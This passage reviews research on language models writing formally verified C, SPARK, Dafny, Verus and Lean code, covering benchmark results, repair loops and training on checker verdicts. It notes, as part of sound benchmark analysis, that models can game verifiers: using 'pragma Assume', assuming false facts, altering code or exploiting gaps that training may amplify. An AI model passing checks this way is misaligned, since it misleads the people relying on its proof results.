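Size is only part of the explanation. The power steering backup had 5 low-level requirements, the fluid warning 11 and the brake lights 17, and a program must meet all of them to pass. If a model meets each requirement independently with the same probability, that probability has to be about 93% for 10 of the 14 power steering programs to pass. Roughly 7 of the 14 fluid-warning programs and 4 or 5 of the 14 brake-light programs should then have passed.

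Another likely cause is behaviour that extends over many calls. A scheduler runs each module every 10 milliseconds, and the fluid warning must not flicker when the fluid sloshes. The module therefore keeps a timer that rises with each low reading and falls with each normal one. The warning comes on when the timer reaches an upper limit and goes off when the timer reaches zero. Between those values, the warning stays as it was. The module must also initialise correctly on the first call after the truck starts.

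A model could easily make a small mistake here, such as resetting the timer to zero after a single normal reading. The code would compile and could follow every coding rule. But if every fourth reading were normal and the rest low, the correct timer would climb to its limit, while the faulty one would keep restarting from zero and might never trigger the warning. A proof against the right contract would catch the mistake.

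Amilon and colleagues struggled to write the contract for the fluid warning themselves, because the English requirements were poor and assumed familiarity with Scania's conventions. For instance, each value in the truck's shared database carries a status field, which Scania interprets in its own way. The researchers could resolve such questions by reading Scania's existing code, but a model that has only the requirements may have to guess.

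### Single reads and single writes

One common way the programs in the 2025 study broke the non-functional requirements was by giving a variable a wider scope than it needed, for example by making it visible to a whole file when only one function used it. Öztop's analyser often found this fault too, and it is easy to repair.

The other common fault was breaking the single-read and single-write patterns. Patil and colleagues describe the usual structure of a Scania module: it reads all its inputs from the shared database, computes the results and finally writes its outputs. This sketch breaks the pattern in both directions:

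```c
void brake_10ms(void)
{
    write_brake_light(OFF);           /* first write  */
    if (read_pedal() == PRESSED)      /* first read   */
    {
        write_brake_light(ON);        /* second write */
    }
    write_pedal_log(read_pedal());    /* second read  */
}
```

The module runs one step at a time, but the rest of the truck's software keeps running during those steps. If another module reads the brake light signal between the two writes, it gets the value "off" while the driver is braking. If the pedal signal changes between the two reads, the log does not match the light. The fix is to read the pedal signal once into a local variable, compute the light's state, and write it once.

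A functional proof can miss both problems. The postcondition describes the values when the function returns, so it does not cover a wrong value that lasts a few microseconds during execution. And a proof that treats the module as running alone assumes that two reads in a row return the same value. Here the coding rule covers errors that the proof leaves out, so a proved program still needs to be checked against the rule.

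### The 2026 follow-up

Patil and colleagues used a short list of style rules, and the 2025 study used requirements that only partly overlap with MISRA. Amilon and colleagues added a check against MISRA C:2012 itself. Their toolchain compiles a module, runs the Frama-C proof, checks MISRA compliance with the open-source analyser Cppcheck, and finally runs a new tool called VerNFR.

VerNFR checks how a module interacts with other modules. An engineer lists the functions the module must offer and the outside functions it may call, and the tool reports any departure from the list. A functional proof does not rule out forbidden calls, because a call may have no effect on anything the contract mentions. VerNFR covers most of a set of 17 rules, which the researchers drew up partly from faults in earlier model-written code. It does not check for repeated reads or writes.

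The researchers ran the toolchain on Scania's own code for two modules, the steering fluid warning and a gearbox controller that protects an electric motor from overspeeding. They then asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o to write the same modules. The table gives their reported results.

| Module and programmer | Frama-C proof | MISRA check | VerNFR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gearbox: Scania's engineers | Proved | 6 required violations | Passed |
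| Gearbox: Claude Sonnet 4.6 (2 programs) | Proved | Passed | Passed |
| Gearbox: GPT-4o | Proved | Failed | Passed |
| Steering fluid: Scania's engineers | Proved | 4 required and 2 advisory violations, all in included files | Passed |
| Steering fluid: Claude Sonnet 4.6 (2 programs) | Timed out | Failed | Passed |
| Steering fluid: GPT-4o | Timed out | Failed | Passed |

For the gearbox, the engineers' code and GPT-4o's both do what the contract requires but break MISRA rules, the reverse of the pattern in the earlier studies. Four of the engineers' six violations are missing braces (Rule 15.6), and the other two are type conversions. Amilon and colleagues think these violations appear because Scania has adapted the MISRA rules for its own use, while Cppcheck applies the standard version. A strict MISRA project would need approved deviations for them. As in the AUMOVIO comparison by Zinovyeva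 and colleagues, a model's code can do better than production code on a rule checker without being better software.

Both of Sonnet's gearbox programs passed every check, the best result for a vehicle module in any of these studies. Sonnet wrote one of them without being given the list of permitted calls. Amilon and colleagues suspect that the model could work out which functions to use from the names in the supplied header files.

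The failures on the steering fluid module are harder to interpret. The MISRA violations that Cppcheck reported for the engineers' version were all in files that the module includes, so a generated program that includes the same files could fail even if its own code has no violations. The proof results are more informative, but a timeout does not show that a program is wrong. Frama-C proved the engineers' version in about 8 seconds but timed out after 600 seconds on each of the models' versions. If a program uses helper functions, the proof normally needs a contract for each of them, which the model also has to write. Sonnet's programs were also about twice as long as the engineers' 88 lines, but GPT-4o's had only 83 lines and still timed out, so length does not fully explain the timeouts.

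The table describes six generated programs that the researchers chose as representative, far too few to estimate a success rate. But it shows that the 2025 percentages are a poor guide to what newer models can do. The newest model in these studies, Sonnet 4.6, dates from February 2026, and developers have released stronger ones since.

Better models do not remove the work of writing the specification. Patil and colleagues asked whether completing a specification might take more effort than a model saves by writing the code. For the 88-line fluid module, Amilon and colleagues wrote 236 lines of ACSL and another 35 lines to describe the interface. Specifying each module and verifying the engineers' version took about two weeks of one engineer's time, although some of the contracts came from earlier projects.

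Neither the 2024 nor the 2026 experiment on Scania's modules sent the verifier's errors back to the model, so the full pipeline remains untested on truck software. Scania advertised a student project for early 2026 on repairing faulty C programs, with proof results, failing tests and coding-rule violations as alternative kinds of feedback.

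## Controlled tests of models adding proof annotations to SPARK programs

Cramer and McIntyre used Marmaragan to test feedback from the proof tool, GNATprove, on SPARK programs. They took programs that GNATprove had already proved, deleted some of the annotations, and asked GPT-4o to add enough new ones for the proof to succeed again. They used the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, which is now more than two years old. McIntyre released the code, *Marmaragan* (2024), in August 2024.

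### Deleting annotations and asking for them back

The task is like deleting the invariants from `Double_Number` and asking the model to rediscover `Result = 2 * Count`, or something equally strong.

Marmaragan's prompt contains the program's specification and implementation files, along with GNATprove's messages about the stripped program. GPT-4o must add pragmas, such as `Loop_Invariant` or `Assert`, without being told which kind is missing or where. It may also add `for` loops and `if` statements that contain only pragmas, which can help when a proof must establish a fact for each array element in turn. It must return the whole implementation file.

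Cramer and McIntyre fixed the budget, *n*(*r* + 1), at 12 candidates per case and divided it in five ways, from 12 candidates with no retries to 2 candidates with five retries.

Cramer and McIntyre report using 16 programs, but the sources they list add up to 18: five from Argu, two from a SPARK tutorial and 11 from SPARK by Example, a collection of common algorithms. They do not explain the difference. They deleted annotations according to five schemes and kept a case only if GNATprove then reported something unproved, which left 71 cases. The scores count these cases rather than programs, and a single program can supply several.

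| What they deleted | Cases | Solved in at least one of five runs | Solved in a single run |
|---|---|---|---|
| All invariants, variants and assertions in the file | 14 | 5 | 2–3 |
| The last invariant of every loop | 12 | 6 | 3–4 |
| One assertion | 7 | 7 | 5–7 |
| All pragmas in one loop | 16 | 4 | 0–3 |
| The last invariant of one loop | 22 | 14 | 6–12 |
| Total | 71 | 36 | 18–24 |

GPT-4o did best when only one assertion was missing and worst when it had to annotate a whole loop from scratch. Surprisingly, it solved a larger share of cases when the entire file had no annotations (5 of 14) than when only one loop had none (4 of 16), probably because the single-loop scheme used only loops with at least two invariants, which excluded the easiest ones.

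### What the 50.7% counts

Cramer and McIntyre's main result is that Marmaragan solved 36 of 71 cases (50.7%). This figure pools all five runs and counts a case as solved if any run solved it, so GPT-4o had up to 60 candidates per case, five times the stated budget of 12. The individual runs solved 18 to 24 cases, and reruns of the two best settings solved 25 and 26, so the success rate within the budget was between 25% and 37%.

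Pooling makes a large difference when success depends partly on luck. A model with a one-in-four chance of solving a case in each run has a 76% chance of solving it at least once in five independent runs. The best of the five runs solved 24 cases, so at least 12 of the 36 successes were cases that this run missed.

The pooled figure is still useful for someone willing to pay for 60 attempts, since GNATprove rejects bad candidates automatically and only one attempt needs to work. But comparisons with other tools that make about a dozen attempts should use the lower figures.

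These percentages are also less precise than 71 cases would suggest, because the cases come from fewer than 20 programs and the same loop can appear under several schemes. A model that handles one program well may solve a whole group of cases.

Cramer and McIntyre also tried a chain-of-thought prompt, which asked GPT-4o to explain in plain language why the check was unproved before trying to fix it. With six candidates and one retry, this prompt solved 25 cases, compared with 24 and 26 for the ordinary prompt at the same setting. The ordinary prompt already told the model to work "logically and step by step", so the result shows only that one way of asking for reasoning was no better than another.

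### Invariants for C

Jansen, Richter and Wehrheim had already tested a model on a similar task in C. In *Can ChatGPT support software verification?* (2023), they asked GPT-3.5 for loop invariants for 106 programs with one loop each. Frama-C confirmed at least one valid invariant for 75 of them, but a valid invariant may not help with the proof. In one program, a loop counts `x` down from `n` and `y` up from 0, and the program then asserts that `y` equals `n`. The invariant `y >= 0` is valid but doesn't help prove the assertion, while `x + y == n` is enough to prove it.

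By this stricter standard, GPT-3.5's invariants enabled Frama-C to prove 22 programs that it could not prove without them, compared with 28 for human-written invariants. In half of the 22, GPT-3.5 succeeded by copying the program's final assertion, a shortcut that works only on fairly easy loops.

Kamath, Senthilnathan and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Inductive Loop Invariants using Large Language Models*, found that GPT-4 often produced the right invariants but spread them across several answers. They requested 15 answers for each of 469 single-loop C programs. For 293 programs, at least one answer was enough by itself. They then combined the invariants from all 15 answers and repeatedly removed those that Frama-C could not confirm, which raised the total to 383.

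This kind of pruning could also have helped Marmaragan. Suppose a proof needs two invariants, and two candidates each contain a different one of them plus a false invariant. GNATprove rejects both candidates, although the two good invariants together would complete the proof. Marmaragan evaluates each candidate as a whole, so it cannot combine the good invariants from both.

Showing the model solved examples, which Marmaragan's prompt lacks, might also help. In *LLM For Loop Invariant Generation and Fixing*, Akhond, Chakraborty and Uddin (2025) tested the same version of GPT-4o on 210 loop problems written as logical formulas. With 50 candidates per problem, GPT-4o solved 40% without guidance, 49% with instructions about invariants, and 76% with solved examples of similar problems. Instructions and examples together reached 78%, but that figure excludes more than half of the prompts because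 they were too long for the model, so the 76% result is more reliable.

Newer models are considerably better at writing invariants. *Quokka* (Wei, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 866 longer C programs, and GPT-5.2 produced verified invariants for 710 of them, against 487 for Claude Opus 4.1. The verifier in this test can also find invariants by itself, so given 500 seconds per program, it proved only one more program with GPT-5.2's help than without it. GNATprove relies much more on the invariants that the programmer writes, so a SPARK user has more to gain from a model that can write them.

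### New attempts or repairs

Marmaragan's five runs compare ways of dividing a fixed number of candidates between fresh attempts and retries.

| Candidates per round (*n*) | Retries (*r*) | Cases solved, of 71 | Solved in rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0 | 20 | – |
| 6 | 1 | 24 | 26 |
| 4 | 2 | 24 | 25 |
| 3 | 3 | 20 | – |
| 2 | 5 | 18 | – |

Cramer and McIntyre conclude that a balance of fresh attempts and retries works better than either alone. Their reruns support this to some extent, since a lucky score usually falls on repetition and both of the settings they reran scored higher. But they did not rerun the other three settings. The 24 cases solved with six candidates and one retry also depend heavily on one scheme, which deletes the last invariant of one loop. This setting solved 12 of the 22 cases in that scheme, while the others solved 6 or 7.

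The comparison also can't show why a retry helps, because each retry gives the model a new attempt, its own failed code and GNATprove's messages together. Separating these effects requires a control like the one in *Repair, Retry, and the Cost of Hindsight* (2026), a study of proofs in the Lean language that replaces the verifier's messages with messages about a different problem.

Other work with models of that generation found only modest benefits from repair. When Kamath and colleagues split their 15 GPT-4 answers into 8 fresh attempts and 7 repairs, they solved 398 programs instead of 383. Akhond and colleagues gave GPT-4o 420 incorrect invariants to repair. It fixed 6% when given only the verifier's error message, and 16% when also given the variable values that caused the failure. These rates are much lower than the 76% for fresh generation, but that figure allows 50 attempts at each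 problem.

In one failed series of repairs, the verifier rejected GPT-4o's invariant because it did not hold when `n` was −1. GPT-4o changed the invariant to cover −1, but the new version failed at −2. After several more patches, GPT-4o returned to its original invariant and the cycle began again. Each counterexample was accurate, but GPT-4o treated it as a special case instead of finding an invariant that held for every value.

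Recent evidence suggests that the value of repairing a failed attempt, rather than starting afresh, depends on the model. For the open model GPT-OSS-120B, *AlgoVeri* (2026) reports that repair was no better than fresh attempts with the same total budget, and often worse, although the strongest models in the study kept improving with feedback. *VeriContest* (2026) includes a task much like Marmaragan's, in which the model is given a contract and correct code and must write the proof. Over ten attempts, GPT-5.5's success rate rose by 34 percentage points with repair but by only 10 with independent attempts. Qwen 3.6 and GLM-4.7-Flash solved no more than 4% either way. Marmaragan's best settings for GPT-4o are therefore unlikely to be the best for a current frontier model, for which more of the budget should probably go to repair.

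### What the test leaves out

Much public SPARK code was available when OpenAI trained GPT-4o, so the model might have remembered some of the missing annotations. The verified tool Argu provides a check on this, because Cramer wrote it for a niche subject, the mathematical theory of argumentation, and published it after GPT-4o's training data ended. Over the five runs, GPT-4o solved 16 of the 36 Argu cases (44%) and 20 of the other 35 (57%). Memory therefore cannot explain most of the results. It may explain some of the gap between the two rates, but Argu's programs may also be harder.

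A more serious weakness is that Marmaragan counts a case as solved whenever GNATprove reports no errors and no unproved checks. Cramer and McIntyre do not describe testing whether GPT-4o changed the executable code or used `pragma Assume` to make a check pass. The prompt forbids changes to the code but invites the model to add pragmas, and `Assume` is a pragma. The model could not alter the contracts in the specification files because it returned only the implementation file.

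The risk is well known from similar tests in Dafny, another language designed for proof. *DafnyBench* (2024) also removes annotations and asks a model to restore them, but it counts a success only if the model keeps every contract and does not tell the verifier to assume something false. *DafnyPro* (2026) reports that cheating inflated some earlier success rates. Cramer and McIntyre mention no cheating by GPT-4o, but only an inspection of the 36 successes could rule it out.

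The task also leaves out much of the work of proving a new program. People had already written the contracts and arranged the code so that GNATprove could prove it. Every case therefore had a solution. A programmer with new code can't assume that one exists, because an unproved check may point to a real bug. The programmer then needs to change the code, which Marmaragan's prompt forbids. A model could do very well on this benchmark and still waste hours on new code looking for an invariant to prove something false.

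Agents have since done more than restore annotations. In *The Prover Is the Judge*, Philipp (2026) describes agents that wrote and proved whole SPARK systems at secunet, the security company where Cramer also works. *SPARK is now in the vericoding benchmark* announces a test in which models write the program itself from a specification.

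## Benchmarks in which models write whole SPARK programs

A model that writes a SPARK program from scratch can choose code that is easy to prove. Two public test sets measure this skill: AdaCore's ada-eval and a SPARK version of the vericoding benchmark, which already covered Dafny, Lean and Verus (a proof tool for Rust). Both are small, and their published scores come from individuals posting on the Ada forum. The posts show more about how models and tests go wrong than about how often models succeed.

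### Building, proving and testing in ada-eval

AdaCore's ada-eval scores each program separately on whether it builds, whether GNATprove proves it and whether it passes tests. Steelman is a 14-billion-parameter model fine-tuned for Ada. In a forum thread of the same name, its developers posted its results on the 19 SPARK tasks beside those of Claude Opus 4.6.

| Model | Built | Proved | Passed tests |
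|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 of 19 | 9 of 19 | 12 of 19 |
| Steelman R7 | 11 of 19 | 3 of 19 | 10 of 19 |

At least three of Opus's programs and at least seven of Steelman's passed their tests without a complete proof. Steelman's developers had previously checked its SPARK output only by compiling it. They attributed Opus's lead to loop invariants and ghost functions.

The totals don't show how many of the proved programs also passed their tests. Assuming that only programs that build can pass tests, four of Opus's 16 programs built but failed, so anywhere from five to all nine of the proved programs could be among the 12 that passed. This matters because a proved program that fails a test usually has a contract that leaves out something the test checks. *AxDafny* (2026) tests verified Dafny programs by compiling them to Python and running them on the tests from the original programming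 problems.

The scores are also imprecise because there are only 19 tasks. Opus proved 9 of them, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 27% to 68% for its success rate. Steelman proved one task, `truncate_number`, for which Opus's program did not build.

Opus 4.6 is now several releases old, and newer models probably do much better. In *Best LLMs for ADA (SPARK)*, a poster who calls ada-eval "my benchmarks" reports that frontier models do extremely well on it, but gives no scores and warns that the problems are small. The same poster ranks GLM 5.2, DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K3 as the best open models. These open models do best with close guidance and a single command, run after every step, that checks the build, formatting, Silver proof and tests. AdaCore has since published an account in which an engineer says that agents with frontier models can write ordinary SPARK and prove it to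 Silver unaided.

### The SPARK track of the vericoding benchmark

"Vericoding" means generating proved code from a formal specification. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, contrast it with "vibe coding", where a model writes code from an informal description and nobody proves it correct. Each of their tasks is a file with fixed definitions at the top, a contract, and blanks for the program and its proof. The model fills in the blanks, and a script searches its answer for known ways of cheating, then runs the proof tool. The model usually gets five attempts.

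A programmer who has used Ada since 1987 built the SPARK track and announced it in *SPARK is now in the vericoding benchmark*. The track has 26 tasks translated from the Dafny set, each with a reference solution. GNATprove generates 387 proof obligations for the reference solutions, about 15 per task, and proves all of them.

The track also includes negative controls, which are submissions that the scoring script must reject. They include programs with the wrong behaviour, programs with syntax errors, and programs that use `pragma Assume` or `SPARK_Mode => Off` to avoid proof. The script also fails any run in which GNATprove generated no checks. Without this rule, a program that GNATprove skipped would get full marks because it would have no unproved checks. The contributor admits having once made this mistake. Cramer and McIntyre describe no such safeguard for Marmaragan. But the track's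 announcement does not mention a control for `pragma Annotate`, which can also suppress a failed check.

### From 0 to 25 with the same model

The contributor tested Qwen3-Coder, an open model with 30 billion parameters, on a single graphics card at home. It solved none of the 26 tasks under the benchmark's usual rules, which give the model five attempts and GNATprove's messages after each failure.

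Every failure occurred because the program did not initialise an array. The loop below, which computes running products, shows how this can happen. For the input 2, 3, −4, it returns 2, 6, −24.

```ada
Product := (others => 0);            --  gives the whole array a value
Product (Input'First) := Input (Input'First);
for K in Input'First + 1 .. Input'Last loop
   Product (K) := Product (K - 1) * Input (K);
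   --  loop invariants go here
end loop;
```

If `Product` is an output of the procedure, SPARK normally requires every element to have a value when the procedure returns. GNATprove's flow analysis generally treats an array as one object. Except in some simple loops that it recognises, it does not accept assigning elements one at a time as initialising the array, even if every element is assigned. The top line solves this problem by assigning zeros to the whole array first. It looks redundant to anyone used to other languages, because the loop overwrites every zero.

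Qwen wrote a sound loop invariant, which is usually the hard part, in 22 of the 26 tasks. Its score of zero is therefore weak evidence of how well it reasons about loops. GNATprove's messages were not enough for the model to find the missing step, even over five attempts.

The contributor then added a short prose explanation of the idiom to the prompt. With this explanation fixed and one attempt per task, Qwen solved 19 tasks. In a second run with the same model, the explanation could be revised between rounds, and the total rose to 25.

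The contributor attributes 19 of the 25 successes to the fixed explanation alone and another four to prose written for earlier projects, so at most two came from anything learned during the run. Four of the tasks also closely resembled ones used in writing the prose. Without them, the scores are 15 of 22 with fixed prose and 21 of 22 with revision. The contributor did not count a further task, finding the index of the largest element, because it was solved only after someone had read a correct answer.

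According to the announcement, nine frontier models averaged 79.9% on the same tasks in Dafny. They had no comparable explanation of Dafny's idioms, so this doesn't show that Qwen outperformed them. The 26 tasks chosen for SPARK are considerably easier than most of the Dafny set, on which the same nine models' scores in Bursuc and colleagues' results average only about 54%. The announcement gives no score for a frontier model on the SPARK versions.

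### Tasks that no program can pass

The contributor later found defects in the tasks and described them in *A benchmark for SPARK proof work*. Four tasks had postconditions that contradict themselves, so no program that returns a result could meet them. One was unprovable because of the definitions at the top of the file, which the model may not edit. At least one more, the cumulative product, needed a lemma that the provers lacked.

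These counts are hard to reconcile with the earlier announcement. If all 26 reference solutions had valid proofs, and Qwen's programs passed 25 of the tasks, four of those tasks could hardly have had contradictory postconditions. A procedure with contradictory postconditions can be proved only if it never returns or no input meets its precondition. The defects may belong to a wider set of translations, but the post names only the cumulative product. The contributor says the 25 passes should be read with the defects in mind.

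Some of the contradictions may also predate the SPARK translation. Bursuc and colleagues deliberately included some incomplete and inconsistent specifications in their release, because repairing specifications is part of verification work. They also inspected a sample of the successful answers in all three languages and found that roughly 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations. Weak specifications can raise a model's score by accepting trivial programs, and contradictory ones lower it, but readers can't detect either problem from the pass rate.

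The contributor proposes an easy test for the second problem, which is to give the model the known correct answer when every attempt at a task fails. If the proof still fails, the task or the prover is at fault. Better still, a benchmark could publish a proved solution to every task. This would rule out impossible tasks but not weak contracts, because solutions can be proved against those too.

### How bounded integers change a task

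The cumulative product shows how a small change in a specification can make a proof much harder. In the SPARK version, which its contributor describes in *Proving a cumulative-product loop with a bounded result type*, the input holds at most 14 numbers, each between −4 and 4. The result type ranges from −4<sup>14</sup> to 4<sup>14</sup> (±268,435,456). The largest possible product is exactly 4<sup>14</sup>, so every result fits.

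GNATprove nevertheless reports that the multiplication might go out of range. The types alone allow the previous product to be 4<sup>14</sup> already, and multiplying that by 4 would exceed the limit. GNATprove needs to know that the product can only have grown that large by the last element. An invariant can provide this by stating that after *n* elements, the product is at most 4<sup>*n*</sup> in size.

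To prove that this invariant survives another pass, GNATprove has to show the following:

1. Before the pass, the product is at most 4<sup>*n*</sup> in size.
2. The next input is at most 4 in size, so the new product is at most 4<sup>*n*</sup> × 4.
3. 4<sup>*n*</sup> × 4 equals 4<sup>*n*+1</sup>, so the new product is within the new limit.

The proof fails at step 3 because the provers lack this identity when the exponent is a variable. The contributor gave the correct invariant to three models of very different sizes, and all three wrote the right algorithm and bound, but GNATprove still rejected the programs. A longer time limit might not have helped. The contributor was using GNATprove's level 2, which, according to a reply in a duplicate of the thread, already runs three provers for up to five seconds each. Level 4 runs the same three for up to a minute.

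Another forum member suggested replacing the powers with a table of the constants 1, 4, 16, 64 and so on up to 4<sup>14</sup>. The provers can then compare neighbouring entries without a general law about exponents. The contributor later confirmed that this was the solution. Whether the task is defective is debatable, because the vericoding format lets models add helper definitions and lemmas. A strong model could therefore supply the table itself, as a human proof engineer would.

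This difficulty doesn't arise in Dafny, because its standard integers have no upper limit. SPARK also offers unlimited integers through its `Big_Integer` type, and the contributor found that the postcondition proves cleanly with them. The contract then still guarantees the correct product, but no longer guarantees that the product fits in the space available, which matters in an embedded controller.

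Eight of the nine frontier models solved the cumulative product task in Dafny, and none solved it in Verus or Lean. The contributor attributes the whole difference to bounded integers. This is plausible for Verus, where programs use Rust's fixed-size integers. It is less convincing for Lean, whose standard integers are unbounded like Dafny's, so the Lean failures probably have another cause.

### Scores in Dafny, Verus and Lean

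Much larger tests in the other three languages show how much results depend on the language, the tasks and the number of attempts. Bursuc and colleagues tested nine models on 2,334 Dafny tasks, 2,166 Verus tasks and 2,361 Lean tasks. *AlgoVeri* uses only 77 tasks, but they come from classical algorithms, such as those for balanced trees and shortest paths, and have equivalent contracts in every language.

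| Language | Vericoding: best single model | Vericoding: solved by any of nine models | AlgoVeri: Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 67.5% | 82.2% | 40.3% |
| Verus | 30.9% | 44.2% | 24.7% |
| Lean | 17.9% | 26.8% | 7.8% |

Bursuc and colleagues attribute the lower Verus scores to overflow, Verus's newness, and its separate types for proofs and for running code. They suggest that the Lean scores suffered because models had trained mostly on mathematical theorems and saw the state of the proof only five times per task. AlgoVeri objects that the vericoding tasks are not equivalent across languages, because one version may require only that array indices stay in bounds while another requires full correctness. AlgoVeri's own tasks avoid this problem, and the languages still rank in the same order.

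AlgoVeri's scores also exclude programs that the proof tool accepted but another model judged not to solve the task as intended. In Dafny, the tool accepted 43 of Gemini's programs, and 31 of those passed this review. Some of the rejected programs assumed something false to make the proof succeed. Others satisfied the contract with a simpler algorithm than the task requested.

These scores are already out of date. Yao (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*, tested GPT-5.4 on 423 of the vericoding benchmark's Lean tasks. The model solved 24.6% in a setup close to the original, with five attempts and no reasoning before each answer. Yao then let it reason, see its earlier attempts and search Lean's mathematical library. It solved 60.3% with up to ten calls to the model per task, and 95.0% with up to 50. The extra calls raised its score on the hardest group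 of tasks, arithmetic on very large numbers, from 19% to 87%. Yao considers the benchmark effectively saturated.

Dafny scores have risen too. *Inductive Deductive Synthesis* (Agarwal, Krentsel and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of agents that writes a program and its proof together in small steps. The proof tool checks each unfinished version, so the agents can abandon a bad design before finishing it. The system solved 65 of AlgoVeri's 77 tasks, while Gemini solved 31.

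A model's score on a SPARK benchmark probably depends just as heavily on the number of attempts and the help it receives. Qwen's results suggest this, since one explanation raised its score from 0 to 19 even though it had fewer attempts. A test that allows five attempts without tools or guidance poorly reflects how programmers now use agents.

The closest evidence on bounded arithmetic comes from Rust. On the Verus proof task in *VeriContest*, GPT-5.5 solved only 13.95% of the problems on its first attempt. Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*, translated all 1,007 of the benchmark's Rust programs and their contracts into Lean, where each proof must rule out overflow. Agents running Claude Opus 5.5 proved all of them. The researchers also tried Opus 5.5 on the original Verus task for the 50 problems with the longest reference proofs,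 and it proved 49. Fixed-size integers were clearly not a major obstacle to these proofs, though the agents did not have to write the programs.

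## Training experiments that use the checker's verdict

Nearly all the experiments so far used the checker to assess a model's output, without changing the model. A few researchers have instead trained models on the checker's verdicts. This can make a model comply with the rules more often on its first attempt, but it can also teach the model what the checker doesn't detect.

### Filtering outputs and changing the model

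The generate, check and repair loop filters a model's output. Philipp used GNATprove to filter code written by agents. *From Natural Language to Verified C* (2026) does the same with Frama-C, and also rejects programs whose contracts do not reflect the English requirement. Neither filter changes the model, so the model is as likely to make the same mistakes on the next task.

Training adjusts the model's weights so that it more often writes code the checker accepts, including code the checker should have rejected. Suppose a model writes 100 programs, and the checker accepts 10 sound ones and 2 that exploit a gap in the check. If researchers only use the checker to filter the model's output, about one accepted program in six is bad, however many the model writes. If they train the model on all 12, it will write both kinds more often, but the exploits may increase faster because they are often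 easier to write. The checker might then accept 60 programs in 100, five times as many as before, of which only 20 are sound, twice as many as before.

### CertiCoder's pairs of compliant and violating code

In the main training experiment for MISRA C, Gou, Yao and colleagues trained versions of the open model Qwen2.5-Coder with 3 to 14 billion parameters to follow MISRA C:2012. Their paper, *CertiCoder*, appeared at the FSE software engineering conference in July 2026.

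Their method turns the checking tool's results into "per-rule contrasts", which set compliant code against code that violates a particular rule. A simple contrast for Rule 15.6, which requires braces, could look like this:

```c
/* violates Rule 15.6 */
while (n > 0U)
    n = next_value(n);

/* complies with Rule 15.6 */
while (n > 0U)
{
    n = next_value(n);
}
```

The rule label gives the model more information than a plain pass or fail. With only a pass or fail, a 60-line program that fails because of one missing pair of braces is marked "non-compliant" as a whole, and the model has to work out from many such examples which line was at fault.

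Training has three stages:

1. **Rule tuning** comes first. Going by the overall design, its purpose is to teach the model which rule each kind of violation breaks.
2. **Supervised fine-tuning** trains the model to imitate good answers. Gou and colleagues call this stage a "cold start", a term that usually means giving a weak model enough basic skill for the next stage to work. If nearly everything a model writes violates some rule, it produces few good programs to learn from.
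3. **Preference optimisation** uses pairs of answers and makes the better one more likely relative to the worse one. Imitation shows the model only what to write, whereas a pair also shows it what to avoid. In CertiCoder, this stage also takes account of the specific rules involved.

For evaluation, Gou and colleagues built a C benchmark from problems on Codeforces, a programming competition site. They split the problems into training and test sets in advance and checked for overlap in several ways. The benchmark measures MISRA compliance (S1), functional correctness (F1), and both in the same program (J1). J1 is the important score because it can't be calculated from the other two. If half of a model's programs comply and half work, J1 could be anything from 0% to 50%.

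The untrained models had a J1 near zero. The abstract says only that CertiCoder raised it to "measurable" levels and "generally" preserved functional correctness. Even a large relative increase from near zero can leave most programs broken or non-compliant.

CertiCoder also outperformed ordinary supervised fine-tuning and SafeCoder, a method for training models to write secure code. Neither baseline uses information about individual rules. These results support the overall design, but the comparison with fine-tuning does not isolate the effect of the rule labels, because CertiCoder also adds a preference stage.

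The choice of problems may partly explain the low starting point. Codeforces programs read input and print an answer, but Rule 21.6 of MISRA C:2012 forbids the standard library's input and output functions. An ordinary solution therefore breaks a required rule, unless the benchmark makes an exception. Embedded code rarely has this problem, so the scores may not carry over to it.

In a smaller project, *CoCoder_Repair*, Fu, Cao and Cai (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Coder to repair violations, using fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. They concentrated on the rules that real projects broke most often, and report that the model outperformed much larger flagship models. Their reinforcement learning uses AI feedback, which normally means that another model judges the answers, and that model can be wrong about a rule that an analyser could check exactly.

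### From text similarity to compilation in Ada

*Copilot for Ada programming language to boost developer productivity* describes the earliest training work on Ada. AdaCore and the consultancy deepsense.ai fine-tuned two early code models, StarCoder and CodeGen, to complete Ada code, without using a verdict on whether the code worked. They lacked a large set of programming tasks with tests, so they scored the output mainly with chrF, which measures how closely a text matches a reference.

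Similarity to reference code is a poor guide to correctness. If the reference has `while Count < X` and the model writes `while Count <= X`, the texts differ by one character but the loop runs once too often. A correct program with different variable names would score worse. AdaCore acknowledges that such measures are unreliable for comparing models and that users still have to judge the output.

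Steelman's training used compilation instead. A self-taught developer built it in about three weeks with AI assistance. According to its model card, *Steelman-14B-Ada v0.3*, the seventh training round used 6,110 pairs of instructions and Ada programs. Language models wrote all of them, and the developer kept only programs that the GNAT compiler accepted. The compiler's verdicts therefore shape the model through its training data, without reinforcement learning.

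The training clearly improved the compilation rate. In the *Steelman* thread, the developer reports that after the fifth round, the model's code compiled for 68.6% of 923 prompts, compared with 35.0% for the Qwen model it started from and 40.3% for Claude Opus 4.6.

| Test | Steelman R7 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's own SPARK tasks: compiled (53 tasks) | 79.2% | 9.4% |
| HumanEval-Ada: compiled (157 tasks) | 85.4% | 83.4% |
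| HumanEval-Ada: compiled and gave the right output | 45.9% | 81.5% |

HumanEval-Ada is an Ada version of a standard set of small programming problems. Steelman's programs compiled slightly more often than Opus's, but only 72 of the 134 that compiled were correct (54%), compared with 128 of about 131 for Opus (98%).

The fifth round of training scored 47.1% on HumanEval-Ada, which tests correctness, up from 34.4% for its base model. The seventh round used nearly twice as many examples but scored about the same, at 45.9%. This may mean that more compiled examples had stopped helping, but the evidence is weak because the developer had also changed the base model and the prompt format.

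The large gap on the developer's own SPARK tasks is probably due more to the test's compiler settings than to SPARK. Those settings enforce layout, capitalisation and spacing, and treat every warning as an error, so a stray space at the end of a line can make a working program fail. On ada-eval's SPARK tasks, Opus built more programs than Steelman.

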